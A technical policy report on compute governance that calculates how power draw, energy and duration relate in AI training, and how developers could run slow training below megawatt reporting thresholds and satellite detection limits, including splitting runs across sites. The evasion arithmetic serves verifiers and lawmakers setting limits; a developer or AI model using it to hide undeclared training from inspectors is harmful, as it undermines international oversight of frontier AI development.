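# Slow AI training runs and power thresholds

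## How power, energy and time are related in AI training

Training a large AI model takes a lot of electricity, and several researchers have proposed that governments use this to check who is training what. For instance, a rule might require owners to declare any site that draws more than a given amount of power. A developer could stay below that threshold by training the same model in a slow run, which uses fewer chips for longer than the developer would otherwise choose. The site then draws less power at any moment but uses about the same total energy.

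### Compute, power and energy

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The developer's computers feed the model huge amounts of data, such as text or code, and after each batch they adjust the model's internal numbers to make its predictions slightly better. Nearly all of this work is simple arithmetic, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one addition or multiplication. The total number of FLOP in a run is its training compute. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the electricity industry's research institute, puts the training compute of xAI's language model Grok 3 at roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

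Ordinary processors are far too slow for this, so developers connect thousands of accelerators (AI chips), which are processors built for the arithmetic of training. The NVIDIA H100 is the usual reference chip. Its speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the 16-bit numbers common in training. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic. Without sparsity, the peak is half that, about 989 trillion FLOP/s. Using 8-bit numbers doubles that peak, and most of the largest runs now use them without sparsity, according to the *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres. To compare sites with different chips, analysts convert each site's computing capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same capacity.

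Chips don't sustain their peak rate for a whole run, because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for other chips. The share of the peak rate that a run achieves is called its utilisation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software quality. The example further down assumes 40%.

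Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity, and energy is the total it draws over time. A site that draws a steady 10 megawatts (MW) uses 240 megawatt-hours in a day and 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 100 days. A limit in megawatts therefore caps the rate but not the total, just as a speed limit doesn't cap how far a car can go. Published figures for data centres usually give peak capacity, the most a site can draw. A site with 100 MW of capacity will probably not draw that much around the clock, as EPRI points out, so multiplying capacity by time overstates the energy it uses.

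The chips account for only part of the power a training site draws. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, but it sits in a server with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. NVIDIA specifies a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts (kW) for its server with eight H100s, or about 1.3 kW per chip. Epoch AI estimates that network switches and other computing equipment outside the servers add about 14%. Cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment then multiply the total by a factor that Epoch AI sets at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Power used by anything other than the chips is called overhead, and facility power is the chips' power plus overhead.

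Multiplying these figures gives 1.7 to 2.0 kW per H100, which is probably too high, because rated maxima overstate what servers draw. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports that an eight-chip server peaked at 8.4 kW under a stress test, 18% below its rating. Applying that correction lowers the range to between 1.4 and 1.7 kW. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* puts the draw at up to about 1.5 kW per H100, including all overhead. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had a peak capacity of around 150 MW when it held 100,000 H100s, or about 1.5 kW each. A reasonable working figure for this chip is therefore 1.5 kW.

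### Why power falls as duration rises

Training compute is the number of chips (N), times the effective rate of each chip (R, its peak rate times its utilisation), times the duration (T):

C = N × R × T

Facility power is the number of chips times the power per chip with overhead (p):

P = N × p

A developer who has settled on a model and a training method has in effect settled on C. The number of chips needed is then C / (R × T), and putting this into the second equation gives

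P = (C × p) / (R × T)

If the chips and their utilisation stay the same, duration is the only quantity left to vary, and it stands in the denominator. Double the duration and the power halves. Energy is power times duration, so the duration cancels:

E = P × T = (C × p) / R

What remains is the amount of computation times p / R, the energy that each useful operation costs.

This example compares a 100-day run on 10,000 H100s, at 40% utilisation of the 16-bit peak and 1.5 kW per chip, with a run on half the chips for twice the time.

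| | Original run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Duration | 100 days | 200 days |
| Training compute | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Facility power | 15 MW | 7.5 MW |
| Cumulative energy | 36 GWh | 36 GWh |

The two energy figures would differ somewhat in practice, because p and R do not stay exactly constant. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how every step in a large run waits for the slowest chip. A smaller group of chips may therefore waste less time and reach a higher utilisation. But a small site may have less efficient cooling, and going from Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.2 to 1.4 raises the energy by 17%. Newer chips would lower it. These corrections are small compared with the halving of the power, but they matter to anyone setting an energy limit with a thin margin.

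Past training runs also show this relation. EPRI reports that the training compute of the largest models has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, while their peak power demand has grown by a factor of only 2.2. The gap is partly due to more efficient hardware and partly to longer runs, which spread the same energy over more time. EPRI puts recent growth in duration at 25–50% a year and assumes annual efficiency gains of 33–52%, based partly on past trends. Dividing 4.2 by both growth factors gives power growth by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 a year, roughly consistent with the reported 2.2. Developers have thus been lengthening their runs for years for commercial reasons, without a rule to avoid, and the largest runs now last more than 100 days.

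### Electricity as a signal

People who design inspection regimes are drawn to electricity because every operation uses energy, and because an inspector can put a meter on the supply cable, outside the operator's control. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring among ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres and training runs, and groups it with the methods a state can use without the other side's consent. An intelligence service might obtain grid records by espionage, or measure activity on the grid with its own devices. Analysts could then estimate FLOP from the energy that reached a site, though Wasil and colleagues warn that measurements this coarse may catch only large violations.

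*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how power data could be used to find unknown sites and check known ones. To find unknown sites, analysts would look for large unexplained loads on the grid and on off-grid generators. At a known site, inspectors would calculate how much power the declared chips should draw and compare that with the site's actual draw. A higher actual draw would suggest undeclared chips. The comparison is difficult when a building contains both old and new chips, or both AI chips and other computers.

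Whether inspectors can find a site by searching for its load on the power grid depends on the site's size. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, based on NVIDIA's server rating and excluding cooling. A load that large is hard to miss. Colossus alone accounted for 5% of the Memphis utility's peak demand. But by the same method, 5,000 H100s draw only about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes, which Scher and Thiergart judge too little to reveal a secret site. Because developers can also split one run across several sites, Scher and Thiergart would rather have inspectors track chips from the factory onwards than look for buildings.

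Baker and colleagues propose a different use for power meters. The meters would sit inside declared data centres and support compute accounting, in which inspectors estimate how much computing took place and check that the declared work explains nearly all of it. Satellite images are only a supplement, because a determined state could evade them. The scheme applies to "large-scale" computing, defined as what thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. Unlike a limit on megawatts, this definition includes time.

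The step from electricity to FLOP is the weak one because the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, and an outside meter measures none of these. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the resulting uncertainty on NVIDIA's older A100 chip. In the worst case, a verifier (the regulator, state or inspectorate that checks compliance) with only the power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could have done in its declared number format. Extra information narrows this uncertainty considerably.

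Recognising the type of work looks easier than measuring its amount. Training alternates between heavy computation and communication among the chips about once a second, and the power draw rises and falls with it. In their study of detection, the same three researchers picked up this rhythm in at least 96% of simulated runs where the operator did not try to hide it, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They had no measurements from a real facility, so the figure still needs to be tested at one. Detection also requires a meter at the site, which a verifier can install only after finding the site.

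### The detection limit and the reporting threshold

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes satellite surveillance as reliable for finding data centres above 10 MW and liable to fail below that level, because smaller sites can use less conspicuous cooling equipment. Large cooling-tower arrays make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and they look out of place beside the small building that a data centre of that size needs. A 1 MW site can use the kind of chillers also found on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive exterior.

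The evidence for this number is thin. It comes from a single image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 MW). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, where the slow run in the table falls. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on one analysis and assumes nobody is trying to hide the site, and that intelligence agencies may do better. However, recognising a data centre in an image is easier than locating one. Epoch AI, which searches with satellite images, news and building permits, estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, and it lists sites below 100 MW as a likely gap. Power records are not enough to identify an AI data centre either, because a steady 10 MW load could equally come from a paper mill, a cryptocurrency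 mine or one of the many ordinary data centres of that size.

Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which leaves little room for overhead. At 1.5 kW per chip, a site that draws 10 MW in total holds closer to 6,700 H100s. Each megawatt will also support more H100-equivalents as chips improve. On its *Google Omaha* page, Epoch AI estimates that this Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for computing equipment, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. That would cut the power needed per H100-equivalent from 1.2 kW to about 0.4 kW. A site just under 10 MW could then do almost three times as much computing as it can today while looking the same in satellite images.

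The 10 MW figure is a detection limit, the size or power draw below which observers cannot reliably find or recognise a site. It depends on the observers' instruments, and it changes when they get better images or when operators start to hide their sites. A reporting threshold is the level above which a rule requires someone to declare a site or a training run. Lawmakers choose this level and can change it, and so far they have mostly set it in FLOP. The two numbers need not match, and a slow run has different implications for each.

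Suppose a rule requires a declaration from every site above 12 MW. The original run in the table, at 15 MW, has to be declared, but the slow run, at 7.5 MW, does not. Even an inspector who found the slow run's site would find no violation. If lawmakers lowered the threshold to 5 MW, the slow run would have to be declared too, but a violation might go unnoticed because the site is below the level at which satellite surveillance is known to work. A threshold on cumulative energy of, say, 30 GWh would cover both runs, since each uses 36 GWh, but it would not help anyone find an undeclared 7.5 MW site.

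## Calculating how long a run below a power limit would take

The equation for power in the previous section, P = (C × p) / (R × T), also gives the duration of a run once a rule fixes the power:

T = (C × p) / (R × P)

P is now the power limit. Testing a limit requires choosing the training compute (C), a chip and its utilisation (which give R), and the facility power per chip (p), then dividing to find how long the run would take.

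### Choosing the inputs

The right value for C depends on which models the rule should cover, and proposals vary widely. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in four proposed international agreements. Two would ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence above 10²⁵. A third would ban runs above 10²⁵, and the strictest would ban them above 10²⁴ and monitor them from 10²². The calculation covers only the final training run. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, points out that AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run, so a developer with only one small site would need extra time for that work.

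The H100 is still the easiest chip to base the calculation on because its figures are well documented. A utilisation of 40% is close to what Meta measured on its largest published run.

Published figures for power per H100 range from about 1.0 to 1.3 kW, and some leave out cooling or other overhead. In its estimate for xAI's model Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's 700 watts by 2.03 for other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses. It then takes three quarters of the result, because average draw during training is typically about three quarters of the peak, and gets 1.28 kW. The calculations below use 1.3 kW rather than the previous section's 1.5 kW, because energy depends on average power and 1.5 kW is a peak figure.

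### The result for H100s

For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the steps are:

- Effective rate per chip: 40% of 989 trillion FLOP/s is 396 trillion FLOP/s.
- Chip time: 10²⁶ FLOP divided by this rate is 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or 70 million H100-hours.
- Energy: 70 million hours at 1.3 kW is 91 GWh.
- Duration: 91 GWh takes 29 days at 130 MW, 380 days at 10 MW and over ten years at 1 MW.

The other rows of the table follow by simple proportion.

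| Training compute | Energy | 130 MW (100,000 H100s) | 10 MW (7,700 H100s) | 1 MW (770 H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.9 GWh | 7 hours | 4 days | 38 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9 GWh | 3 days | 38 days | 380 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 91 GWh | 29 days | 380 days | 10 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 456 GWh | 146 days | 5.2 years | 52 years |

One megawatt for one year is enough for roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. A 10 MW limit therefore barely slows down a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes between five and six weeks. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about a year, which is longer than Epoch AI's estimate of the longest run worth doing, roughly nine months. A rule that bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP is much harder to enforce, because a 1 MW site could break it in just over a month, and 1 MW is a tenth of the size at which satellite surveillance is known to work.

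These durations assume the limit applies to average power draw. If it applies to peak draw, the calculation should use the 1.5 kW figure, and the 10²⁶ FLOP run takes 439 days at 10 MW.

### Newer chips and lower precision

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection trained its language model Beam on NVIDIA's GB300. The report uses a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s for this chip. For sites with the closely related GB200, Epoch AI estimates that peak facility power is 2.44 times the power of the chips alone. If a GB300 draws 1.4 kW, twice as much as an H100, the same multiplier gives 3.4 kW per chip at peak and about 2.6 kW on average. The next table repeats the row for 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, assuming 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak rate of both chips.

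| Chip and number format | Energy | 130 MW | 10 MW | 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 91 GWh | 29 days | 380 days | 10 years |
| H100, 8-bit | 46 GWh | 15 days | 190 days | 5.2 years |
| GB300, 16-bit | 79 GWh | 25 days | 329 days | 9 years |
| GB300, 8-bit | 40 GWh | 13 days | 165 days | 4.5 years |

The 8-bit rows are probably too optimistic, because chips still have to wait for data and developers keep the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. Even in its mostly 16-bit run, Reflection used 32-bit numbers for some operations.

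In 16-bit arithmetic, the GB300 uses only about 13% less energy than the H100 under the assumptions above, a smaller gain than the trend in chip efficiency would suggest. According to Epoch AI, the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40% a year, and that of a broader set by 26%. Three years of improvement would cut the 380 days to 139 at 40% a year, or to 190 at 26%. Much of the recent progress has probably gone into lower-precision arithmetic, which shortens a run only if developers train with it. A verifier should therefore redo the calculation with the specifications of current chips, and use the trend only to decide how often.

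### Checking the formula against real runs

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the model's training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the measured rate as 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip in the main configuration. This implies 26 million H100-hours, or 67 days on all 16,384 chips. With the assumed 40% utilisation, the formula gives 68 days. At 10 MW, the same run would take about 145 days.

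This confirms that 40% utilisation is realistic while a run is in progress, but it doesn't account for time lost to interruptions. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters, includes such losses. It puts the training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and estimates a realistic duration of 90 days on 4,096 chips of the H100's generation. At 40% utilisation, the formula gives only 48 days.

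The energy estimate for Apertus is much closer. The developers assume 560 watts for each module, which contains an ordinary processor as well as the AI chip. With the previous section's allowances for networking (14%) and the building (a factor of 1.2), the run draws about 3.1 MW and uses 6.8 GWh. The formula predicts 6.2 GWh, or 82 days at 3.1 MW. The two errors nearly cancel, partly because a chip that is waiting draws less power. This helps with a power limit, because the duration depends on energy per operation and not on utilisation alone. Apertus also shows that developers can train a model well above the strictest proposed ban in three months with about 3 MW.

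Assuming 40% utilisation works less well for Beam. Reflection trained the model on 23.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words), using 23.4 billion parameters for each token. The usual approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives a total of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 6,144 GB300s would need a week. The run took 21.9 days because utilisation averaged only 18%, and only 77% of the time went into progress that the developers kept. With both figures, the formula gives 20 days.

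Part of the gap probably comes from Beam's mixture-of-experts design. The model uses only a small share of its 501 billion parameters for each token, so the chips do less arithmetic relative to the data they move. Other losses are avoidable. After Reflection fixed its infrastructure, the share of productive time rose to 92% for the last fifth of the run. A verifier estimating how soon a competent developer could finish should not assume such losses will occur.

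### The largest current runs

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run, and estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh, well below the 456 GWh in the table. Most of the difference comes from the assumed chip speed. Epoch AI's figures imply 565 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is 57% of the 16-bit peak or, if xAI used 8-bit arithmetic, a more typical 29% of the 8-bit peak. At 10 MW, using 310 GWh would take 3.5 years instead of 5.2. Epoch AI warns that its inputs come from vague public statements by xAI.

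It isn't clear how large the biggest runs of 2026 are. If compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would reach 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, which would take 26 years at 10 MW. But Ostrovsky, writing in July 2026, puts recent frontier runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth has also not been steady. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though Epoch expects later models to use more again.

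Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs now draw more than 100 MW, and the largest sites could support much bigger runs. It also estimates that Meta's Prometheus site had the computing capacity of 760,000 H100s in May 2026. At 40% utilisation, the site could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in four days. A developer limited to 10 MW would need about a hundred times as long.

### Whether a large model can train on few chips

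The formula treats the number of chips as freely adjustable. A developer can reduce the number almost freely, as the layout of Meta's run shows.

A model with 405 billion parameters doesn't fit on one chip, so Meta spread each copy over 128 H100s. It ran 128 copies side by side on different text and combined their results after every step, which accounts for all 16,384 chips. A slow run uses fewer copies. About 60 fit within a 10 MW limit and six within a 1 MW limit.

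The batch size, meaning the amount of text the model processes between adjustments, limits how far a developer can speed up a run. Meta used batches of 16 million tokens on both 8,192 and 16,384 chips. With twice as many chips, each copy of the model had half as much text per step, and utilisation fell from 43% to 41%. Beyond some point, adding copies leaves each one with too little text to process efficiently. Using fewer copies avoids this problem, because each copy can work through its share of the batch in several rounds before the adjustment, so the model learns the same thing but takes longer.

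Communication is also easier with fewer chips. Meta measured 430 trillion FLOP/s per chip on the smaller group and 400 on the larger one, so halving the chips multiplied the duration by about 1.86 instead of 2. The network in Meta's building connects groups of 3,072 chips at full speed, but the links between groups have only a seventh of the capacity needed for full speed. A run on 3,072 H100s, at about 4 MW, would not need the slower links. Fewer chips also mean fewer hardware failures.

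The traffic within each copy of the model doesn't decrease. Chips that share a layer exchange data constantly, so Meta kept them inside the same server. A slow run therefore needs the same kind of specialised servers as a fast one.

Memory determines the minimum number of chips. Training typically needs about 18 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its latest adjustment, a high-precision copy and two running averages. A model with 405 billion parameters therefore needs 7.3 terabytes, which fills 91 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation. The 770 chips of a 1 MW site could hold at most about 3.4 trillion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models reach this limit with less compute, because all their parameters take up memory even when most are idle. A developer who runs short of memory can discard intermediate results and recalculate them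 when needed, as Reflection did in part of Beam's training, but this requires extra computation.

None of this would stop a developer from staying under a 10 MW threshold. A hundred H100s draw about 0.13 MW, and at that power 10²⁶ FLOP would take 80 years. If a developer used fewer and fewer chips to train a model of Llama's size, the run would become too slow long before the chips had too little memory.

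### Reinforcement learning

The calculation so far covers pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text. Developers now follow it with a large amount of reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, software grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning for Beam used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. That is more than twice the chip-hours of pretraining.

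At an average of 2.6 kW per chip, Beam's pretraining would have used about 8 GWh and its reinforcement learning 18 GWh. A 10 MW site would need 34 days for the pretraining and 75 for the reinforcement learning. An estimate based only on the pretraining compute, assuming 40% utilisation, would have been 11 days for the whole model. Chip-hours or energy are safer to count than FLOP, which are a poor guide to how long reinforcement learning takes. Most of the chips in that phase are generating attempts one token at a time, and they spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory instead of calculating.

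Reinforcement learning adds to the computation a run needs, but developers can slow it down just as easily. The model's attempts at tasks are largely independent of each other, so half as many chips produce roughly half as many attempts per hour. Reflection changed the layout of its training chips several times during the run without losing progress. A long task takes a minimum amount of time no matter how many chips are available, but this again limits only how fast the run can go.

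Splitting the chips between generating attempts and updating the model creates a different problem for a limit that applies to each site. Reflection used 3.9 to 5.4 generating chips for every updating chip. The updating chips would account for only 6 to 7 MW of the 36 MW that 10,500 GB300s would draw at peak. The generating chips need regular copies of the updated model, but they don't have to exchange data at every step of the calculation, so they are easier to house elsewhere. A verifier who looked only at the site with the updating chips could miss most of the run.

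### How sensitive the answer is

Starting from 380 days for 10²⁶ FLOP at 10 MW, the table changes one input at a time.

| Input | New value | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Power per H100 | 1.0 kW | 293 days |
| Power per H100 | 1.5 kW | 439 days |
| Utilisation | 56% | 272 days |
| Utilisation | 21% | 724 days |
| Number format | 8-bit | 190 days |
| Power limit | 5 MW | 761 days |
| Power limit | 20 MW | 190 days |

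The lower utilisation figure is for Apertus, including all its overheads. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) measured the higher one while training small models on 128 H100s, and a frontier model would probably not reach it. The favourable values for power and utilisation give 209 days, and the unfavourable ones give 836. The upper figure is too high because chips with low utilisation also tend to draw less power. A rule that should hold against a capable developer should assume the shorter time.

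Adding sites has the same effect as raising the limit. Scher and Thiergart consider a run split across 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, and suggest that a state could easily afford it even if it cost 30% more. If the run instead took 30% longer, 10²⁶ FLOP would take 38 days, with each site drawing about 6.5 MW.

The engineering inputs thus change the answer by a factor of about four, while the proposed bans differ in training compute by a factor of a thousand. The compute needed for a given level of ability also keeps falling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut it to about a third each year. With chips also becoming 40% more efficient each year, a model that takes 380 days to train at 10 MW today would take about 90 days for a developer who started a year later with new chips and methods.

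## Judging how long a developer would be willing to train

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 1 MW would take 52 years. No developer would start it, because someone who began decades later with better chips would finish first. A power limit caps training compute only if there is also a maximum length of time developers are willing to train. That maximum depends mainly on how fast chips and algorithms improve.

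### Why a later start can win

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer who wants to do as much computation as possible by a fixed deadline, with a fixed budget for chips. Starting later leaves less time to compute, but the same money buys better chips.

Suppose the computing speed that a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate g. A developer who buys chips at time S gets a speed proportional to e^(gS) and uses those chips until the deadline D. The total computation is then proportional to

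F = e^(gS) × (D − S)

Delaying the start raises the first factor at a relative rate of g and shrinks the second at a relative rate of 1 / (D − S). While the deadline is far away, the gain exceeds the loss and the developer should wait. Gain and loss balance when the time left is 1/g, so the best length for the run is

L = 1 / g

g is the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor, so something that triples every year has g = ln 3 = 1.10. Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that the price-performance of chips doubles every 2.46 years, which gives g = 0.281 and a best length of 3.6 years.

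If the deadline is five years away, a developer who starts now gets five years of work at today's speed. One who waits 17 months gets chips that are 50% faster and uses them for about three and a half years, which is worth 5.3 years at today's speed. Waiting four years is a mistake because, although the chips would be about three times as fast, the one year left to use them would be worth only 3.1 years at today's speed.

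These differences are small. If a run lasts x times the best length, the developer gets x × e^(1−x) of the maximum computation. A run of twice the best length still yields 74%, and one of three times the best length yields 41%. This matters for a verifier because a developer with another reason to train slowly, such as a power limit, could go well past 1/g and lose only part of the benefit.

### Estimates from 6.5 months to 3.6 years

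Algorithms also improve while a developer waits. Sevilla and colleagues took the rate of improvement from research on image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result fell 44-fold in seven years (g = 0.541). Spending on training grew faster (g = 1.03), so a developer who waited a year might have almost three times as much to spend. When several things improve at once, the combined rate is the sum of their individual rates.

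| What improves | g | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Chips and budgets, adding new chips during the run | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets, adding new chips during the run | no single rate | 10.2 months |

The last two rows relax the assumption that a developer buys all the chips at the start. A developer that can save the state of a run and resume it on more hardware can start with the money it has and buy more chips as funds arrive. It doesn't have to wait for a bigger budget, so the calculation leaves out budget growth.

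Algorithms are different, because a developer mostly settles on a training method at the start. Sevilla and colleagues added the case that combines both effects in May 2026, crediting Sebastian DeLorenzo with developing it. Their equation can be rearranged as

g(chips) × L + g(algorithms) × M = 1

Here M is the run's total computation, measured in years of work by the chips it started with. If the developer never adds chips, M equals L and the formula reduces to 1/g. Adding chips makes M larger than L. With the rates above, the best run lasts 0.85 years (10.2 months) and does as much work as the original chips would do in 1.4 years. The best length is not 3.6 years because the developer would lose a lot by doing all that work with an old method.

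Epoch AI later updated the estimate with data on language models. It left out budget growth, reasoning that developers can add chips during a run. It assumed that price-performance grows 1.35x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, which gives 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2. Most of the drop from 1.2 years comes from faster algorithmic progress, since the 2022 estimate used a rate equivalent to only 1.7x a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts recent growth in price-performance at 1.49x a year, which would shorten the 8.6 months to 8.0.

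### Why a successful treaty makes slow runs more attractive

All these estimates assume that progress continues. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, asks what happens if an international agreement slows it down. Rahman takes the current rates to be 1.37x a year for chips, 3x for algorithms and 3.5x for spending. At those rates, the formula gives 4.5 months, which is shorter than Epoch AI's figure because Rahman includes growth in spending.

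For the treaty case, Rahman uses the strictest of the proposed agreements, the ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is meant to stop progress in AI chips and algorithms completely. After corresponding with the people who proposed it, Rahman assumes it partly succeeds, with chips improving by 6% a year, algorithms by 50%, and spending growing by 3%. As continuous rates, these add up to only 0.49 a year, so the longest worthwhile run becomes 740 days.

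In a fast-moving field, a two-year run produces a model that is out of date when it finishes. If the treaty works, today's chips and methods stay near the frontier for longer, so the developer loses less by training slowly. If progress stopped, g would be zero and the formula would set no limit on the length of a run.

This has a direct effect on the power threshold. The next table uses the H100 figures from the previous section.

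| Longest run a developer would accept | Training compute at 10 MW | Power needed for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 28 MW |
| 8.6 months | 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 14 MW |
| 740 days | 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 MW |

A threshold of 20 MW would prevent a run of 10²⁶ FLOP if no developer trained for more than 4.5 months. Once developers are willing to train for two years, the threshold has to be about 5 MW to prevent the same run. Lawmakers who set a power limit before a treaty takes effect should therefore expect to lower it afterwards, even if chips hardly improve.

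The 740 days depend heavily on the assumption about algorithms, which contributes 0.41 of the 0.49. If algorithmic efficiency still doubled every year under the treaty, the limit would fall to about 15 months. Some research on algorithms needs few chips, so restrictions on it would probably be the hardest part of the treaty for inspectors to enforce.

Evaders also have to weigh the benefits of a slow run, which requires a smaller and cheaper operation, against a chance of discovery that grows as the run goes on. Rahman expects some evaders, including those training the most capable models, would probably train for as long as the formula allows.

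### What changes when power is the limit

Sevilla and colleagues assume that money is scarce. For a developer below a power threshold, the scarce resource is electricity, and money can't buy more of it. The adaptation below, which is original to this report, replaces computation per dollar with computation per unit of energy and leaves out budgets.

The developer wants to maximise effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. At a fixed power, this is proportional to the energy efficiency of the chips, the efficiency of the algorithms and the time left before the deadline. The best length therefore has the same form as before:

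L = 1 / (g(energy efficiency) + g(algorithms))

The previous section used Epoch AI's estimate that leading chips become 40% more efficient each year. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of the cost of storing or recreating AI-generated content, has similar figures. In 16-bit arithmetic, energy per operation falls by 31% a year, a 1.45x gain in efficiency. At each chip's lowest precision the gain is about 1.7x a year, but that pace is unlikely to last. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little or no room to lower precision further. The same overview reports that speed per chip grows 1.6x a year, but this overstates the gain at a fixed power because newer chips also use more power.

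If efficiency grows 1.4x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, the best training length is 8.4 months. If efficiency grows 1.6x a year instead, to allow for some further gains from lower precision, the best length falls to about 7.6 months.

A developer could also keep replacing its chips with newer ones, staying at the same power. Waiting then matters less, because the run benefits from new chips anyway. If g(E) is the rate for energy efficiency and g(A) the rate for algorithms, the best length becomes

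L = ln(1 + g(E) / g(A)) / g(E)

This gives 9.5 months at 1.4x, or about 9 months at 1.6x. Nobody replaces a site's chips continuously, so a real developer would fall somewhere between the two results.

### Waiting compared with starting now

The same reasoning applies to a developer who has a particular model in mind and wants it as soon as possible. Let D₀ be the duration of the run if it starts today, and W the time the developer waits. The run gets shorter the longer the developer waits, so the model is ready after

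W + D₀ × e^(−gW)

This total is smallest when the remaining run takes 1/g. If D₀ is shorter than that, the developer should start immediately. Otherwise the best wait is ln(g × D₀) / g. The table uses 1.4x for energy efficiency and 3x for algorithms, so every run takes 8.4 months once it starts.

| Target, in today's terms | Power | Start now | Best wait | Total with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
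| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 MW | 12 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 MW | 5.2 years | 17 months | 2.1 years |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 10 MW | 26 years | 30 months | 3.2 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 MW | 10 years | 23 months | 2.6 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 MW | 52 years | 36 months | 3.7 years |

For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 10 MW, waiting to start saves less than a month. For 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it cuts the total time, including the wait, from 5.2 years to about two. With the higher efficiency rate of 1.6x, the developer would wait 16 months and finish the larger run just under two years from now.

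Simple division therefore greatly overstates how much a low power limit protects against very large runs. By that method, halving the limit doubles the duration, but for a developer who waits, it delays the model by less than six months. Cutting the limit to a tenth delays it by 19 months. This holds for any run long enough to make waiting worthwhile. Waiting also reduces the effect of errors in the starting figure. With Epoch AI's lower energy estimate for Grok 4, a run started now would take 3.5 years instead of 5.2, but the total time including the wait would only fall from 25 months to 22.

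The later run reaches the same effective compute with about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁶, and it uses 61 GWh instead of 456. A fixed threshold in FLOP or gigawatt-hours therefore also becomes less strict over time.

A developer could spend the 17 months of waiting running experiments or training smaller models at the site, and some of that work would improve the eventual run. An inspector who finds a 10 MW site in operation therefore can't conclude that the large run has started, or that the developer has given up on it.

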